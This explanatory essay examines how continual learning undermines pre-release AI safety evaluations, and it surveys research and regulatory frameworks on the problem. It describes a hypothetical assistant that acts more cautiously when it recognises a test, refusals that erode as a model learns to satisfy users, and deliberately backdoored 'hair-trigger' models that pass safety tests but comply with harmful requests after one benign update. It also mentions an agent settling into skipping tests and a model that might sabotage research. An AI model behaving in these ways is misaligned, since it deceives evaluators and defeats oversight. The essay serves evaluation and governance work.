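The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation becomes less reliable over time if the model keeps learning. Its example is CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing and then updates its weights as users accept or reject its suggestions. CodeBot might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Its refusals might weaken, because users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and a model that learns to satisfy them will learn to give in. It might also learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously during tests than in normal use.

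CodeBot is hypothetical, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that training on users' approval can weaken behaviour a developer wanted to keep. Testing more often wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from all its inputs could also learn from the tests.

So far, developers have taught models to refuse harmful requests near the end of training and then frozen the weights, so ordinary use can't overwrite the safety training. Some safety researchers call this the last-mover advantage. Safety training loses this advantage if the model keeps training on its work, because the later training could overwrite it. Filtering the pretraining data could also become less effective. A developer may leave out texts about dangerous viruses, but a model that learns on the job could pick up the missing knowledge from its users' documents.

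These arguments establish that a result can go out of date, but not how quickly. The answer depends on how far the model was from danger and how fast it improves:

time until retest = (danger threshold − score − possible error) / fastest plausible gain per week

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, the test could be wrong by up to 5 points, and use adds at most half a point a week. A model that scores 40 before release will then stay below 60 for at least 30 weeks, while one that scores 54 could reach it in two.

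Nobody has published how quickly dangerous capabilities improve after release. On ordinary tasks, Ouyang and colleagues' memories and Cursor's live training mostly brought single-digit gains, which evaluators could allow for with a safety margin. Sudden jumps are harder to allow for. A user can install a skill in minutes, and in *SkillsBench* human-written skills brought much larger gains in some fields. Restricted data could matter even more, since Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets helped as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining computation would have. Evaluators therefore need to test systems with good skills and tools, and add a margin for what they can't obtain.

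Developers already use margins. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds", which should warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before its next full assessment. The company may test more often if progress starts to use up this buffer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

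### Models that one harmless update can break

A margin works less well for behaviour than for skill, because a model may already know how to do harm but decline to help with it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, an ICML paper by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), studied how little training it could take to make such a model help.

Their subject is black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the model's responses. A model passes if it never gives a forbidden response to any request on a list. It is robust if it would still pass after one step of training on a set of examples V, which changes its weights from θ to

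θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where L is the model's error on V and α is the size of the step. Under mild conditions, Bakman and colleagues prove that passing the test never guarantees robustness, whichever responses are on the list and however harmless the examples in V. Even a tester with unlimited questions could not certify that the model is robust.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical responses. For example, a network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Its output equals its input if both weights are 1, and also if w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, so nobody can tell the two versions apart by their responses.

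We now train both versions for one step, with α = 0.01 and an input of 1, on an example where each extra unit of output reduces the error by one unit. Each weight increases by 0.01 times the other weight. In the first version, both weights become 1.01, and the output rises from 1 to 1.02. In the second, w₁ barely changes but w₂ doubles to 0.2, so the output rises to about 2. In a large network, someone could arrange the weights so that this jump produces a forbidden response of their choice. The number of responses they could hide can grow in proportion to the number of hidden weights.

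To test the idea on language models, Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of Llama 3.2 (three billion weights) and Mistral (seven billion), trained to behave well at first but badly after one more step of training on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The table shows how often each model responded safely to harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, before and after one step of training on various harmless examples.

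| Model | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (other instructions) | GSM8K (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The fragile models passed the initial tests about as well as the ordinary ones, or better. After the step on Alpaca, they also revealed facts they had previously withheld, and fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it started giving false answers. The trick needed a large enough step. With α at 0.00001, a tenth of the value used for the table, the models either failed the first test or did not change.

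The ordinary models mostly kept refusing after the same updates, though Mistral became slightly less safe after some of them. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that hair-trigger models arise in normal training. Their theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't make the failure likely for a model that nobody has sabotaged. The danger is greater for a company that builds on weights from a source it can't trust. Milder failures do occur in ordinary models, and the paper cites earlier work in which overfitting a model on ten harmless examples broke its refusals.

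Repeating the safety tests after the update would have caught both fragile models, because the failure appeared immediately. An evaluator could also apply trial updates to a copy of the model before release. A trial update on everyday instructions would have revealed the problem in both models, while one on maths problems would have shown only a modest sign of it in Mistral and almost none in Llama. But a saboteur who knew which trial updates to expect might be able to train the model to pass those too.

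### Testing where learning could lead

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to look months ahead, rather than one step ahead as a trial update does. In their terms, a system's behavioural profile is what it can do and how it tends to behave, and its trajectory is how that profile changes over time. They propose that evaluators put copies of the system in a sandbox, where simulated users give the copies long sequences of tasks. Some of these users behave normally and others try to corrupt the system. The evaluators pause the learning at intervals to measure the profile.

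The records would then serve as training data for a predictive monitor. The monitor would forecast how a deployed copy's profile will change, given its current state and the work ahead of it, and estimate how uncertain that forecast is. Developers could intervene before a copy became dangerous.

A sandbox, like any sample of copies, can miss rare failures. If none of 200 simulated copies became dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The simulation may also leave out something important, because it is hard to invent months of connected events like those in a real agent's memory, such as a shortcut it took in March and the complaint that followed in May. The system might also behave differently if it recognised the sandbox.

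Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper obstacles, drawn from the study of dynamical systems such as the weather. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubled every week, a difference of 0.1% would reach 100% in about ten weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks. Chaos would harm the monitor more than the sandbox, because evaluators might still use the sandbox to learn what share of copies goes wrong, just as climate scientists can describe a typical January without knowing the weather on a particular day.

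The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and doesn't leave. For example, an agent that writes a note early on saying that skipping tests saves time may keep retrieving that note, skip more tests and write more notes like it. Another copy might settle into checking everything. If every copy in the sandbox happens to start out careful, the evaluators will never see the careless pattern, however long they wait.

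One example is enough to prove that a system has either problem, but no number of good runs can prove that it has neither. It is still unclear how common the problems are in practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with systems that already learn through context and memory, then using the results to design learning methods that are easier to evaluate, such as ones in which small differences shrink over time. They accept that there may be no general-purpose learner that avoids both problems, but argue that only this kind of testing can settle whether one exists.

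### Approving how a system may change

Evaluators could also approve an update procedure in advance instead of approving each version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned and limiting how far it may drift from the version that evaluators tested, with automatic retesting if it exceeds the limit. *R-BED* (2026) proposes authorisations that expire on a set date, or earlier if certain listed conditions occur. Evaluators would check whether the old evidence still holds without rerunning every test. The benefits of this scheme are still a hypothesis.

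Each update would have to pass a gate, which could let harmful updates through or reject sound ones. Both kinds of error add up when updates are frequent. Suppose that 1% of 1,752 updates a year are harmful and that the gate stops 95% of those. About one of the roughly 18 harmful updates will get through. If the gate also rejects 5% of the sound updates, the developer will lose about 87 of them. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a gate could avoid every harmful update by accepting nothing, but the system would then stop learning. The paper recommends measuring how many useful updates survive, as well as how many harmful ones get through.

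Looking inside the model could make the gate faster and more reliable. The Oxford initiative suggests that if researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of asking thousands of questions. Inspection could also distinguish the two tiny networks described above, which give identical answers to every question. But most interpretability methods describe a fixed model, and researchers don't have mature tools for tracking a feature as the weights change.

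Medical regulators already approve some changes in advance. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners and release the retrained version only if it still finds at least 95% of strokes.

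Such a program has one purpose, and doctors can usually establish the right answer. The developer of a general assistant couldn't list everything the assistant might learn. A plan for such an assistant would have to specify which abilities it must not gain, and someone would have to keep testing for them.

### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues argue that testing models before release becomes less effective as more capability comes from sources other than the model itself. They would keep those tests but have developers reassess released models when someone finds a new way to improve them. Developers could learn of such methods from public leaderboards, code repositories and social media. They could also forecast gains. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for extra computation, where gains follow emerging scaling laws, and least promising for restricted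 assets, because outsiders don't know what those assets can do.

They would also spread responsibility beyond the model's developer:

- A company whose product is significantly more capable than its base model would test the whole product. Most companies that build on frontier models would not need to.
- Rules for developers as organisations could require an internal review when staff extend a model's reasoning time or discover a powerful scaffold.
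- Rules for agents could restrict what they may access and give each one an identity, so that investigators can trace harm to its source.
- Cloud providers could check who their customers are and look for unusual computing patterns, such as those of a large search for software flaws.

The first of these best suits gains from deployment, because a company that runs an agent can see what the agent's memory has added. Cloud monitoring looks least certain. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it may conflict with privacy law and that dangerous use may look like ordinary heavy use. In case these measures fail, they also recommend making society more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

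Critics could object that regulators should concentrate on the base model because it still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and many of the most impressive systems do use frontier models. Goemans and colleagues answer that cheaper improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if they don't raise the highest level. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies shared the responsibility, though their proposal leaves the developer's own testing in place.

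Responsibility is hard to divide when nobody intended the change in a model. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent who caused the change lacks the expertise to detect it, and the developer that has this expertise may no longer control the model. If the learning happens on the developer's servers, the developer can still inspect each copy, though this reduces users' privacy somewhat. If it happens on the customer's own computer, rules aimed at the developer will be much less effective.

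### When current rules call for a new assessment

The company frameworks are voluntary, and their triggers differ. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies mainly on a schedule, while Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks rely on changes in capability. The table compares them with the main laws and codes that apply to AI.

| Rule | What calls for a new assessment or disclosure | Would gradual improvement from use be enough? |
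|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every 3–6 months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Yes, at the next regular report |
| Google DeepMind | A material gain since the last fully assessed checkpoint that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Yes, once small gains add up |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, including through an unexpectedly large gain from an incremental update | Probably not while gains stay small and expected |
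| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Not if the provider planned for it in the original assessment |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Evidence that undermines the case for accepting the risk, and usually an update every six months for a signatory's most capable models | Yes |
| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the approved plan | Not within the plan |
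| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Only if it meets the developer's own criteria |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's rule, after amendment | Probably as in California |

A fixed evaluation schedule works well for slow change because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a jump in capability. But a six-month gap would allow 876 updates at Composer's pace, and Anthropic's reports can describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's policy requires the company to present evaluations of every public model, but not to repeat every evaluation for each report.

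Google DeepMind checks for material changes after post-training runs and compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small gains can add up to a detectable difference. These checks would still miss capability that a system gains after release from customers' stored memories and tools. To help address this, Google DeepMind also tries to learn from monitoring its products, and it tests models with scaffolds that it expects people to build.

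At OpenAI, a significant new feature can trigger a new assessment, so launching a memory feature would be more likely to trigger one than the memory gradually filling up. If a model has not crossed the company's "High" threshold, versions fine-tuned from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk might stop holding, and it could list a certain amount of learning from use as one of them.

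The EU's AI Act deals with continued learning directly, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs feed back into its later learning. A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider had not planned for it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The voluntary code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

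California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both rely more on disclosure than on state-prescribed tests. In California, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has changed substantially. A developer that sets a high threshold could therefore make many small improvements without issuing a new report.

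Public release is also a late point to test a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that employees could misuse an unreleased model, outsiders could steal it, and the model itself could sabotage research. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely. When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed, it now publishes an analysis within 30 days. This covers some staff use, but the analysis can come after that use has begun.

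Several of these rules apply only to models trained with a large amount of computation. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Wilf-Townsend warns that training computation will become a less reliable guide to capability if models keep improving through use. Cursor updates its models much more often than the large laboratories, but Composer may fall below the thresholds because Cursor built it on an open-weights base. A memory that makes a customer's agent more capable uses no training computation, so it could never push a model over either threshold.
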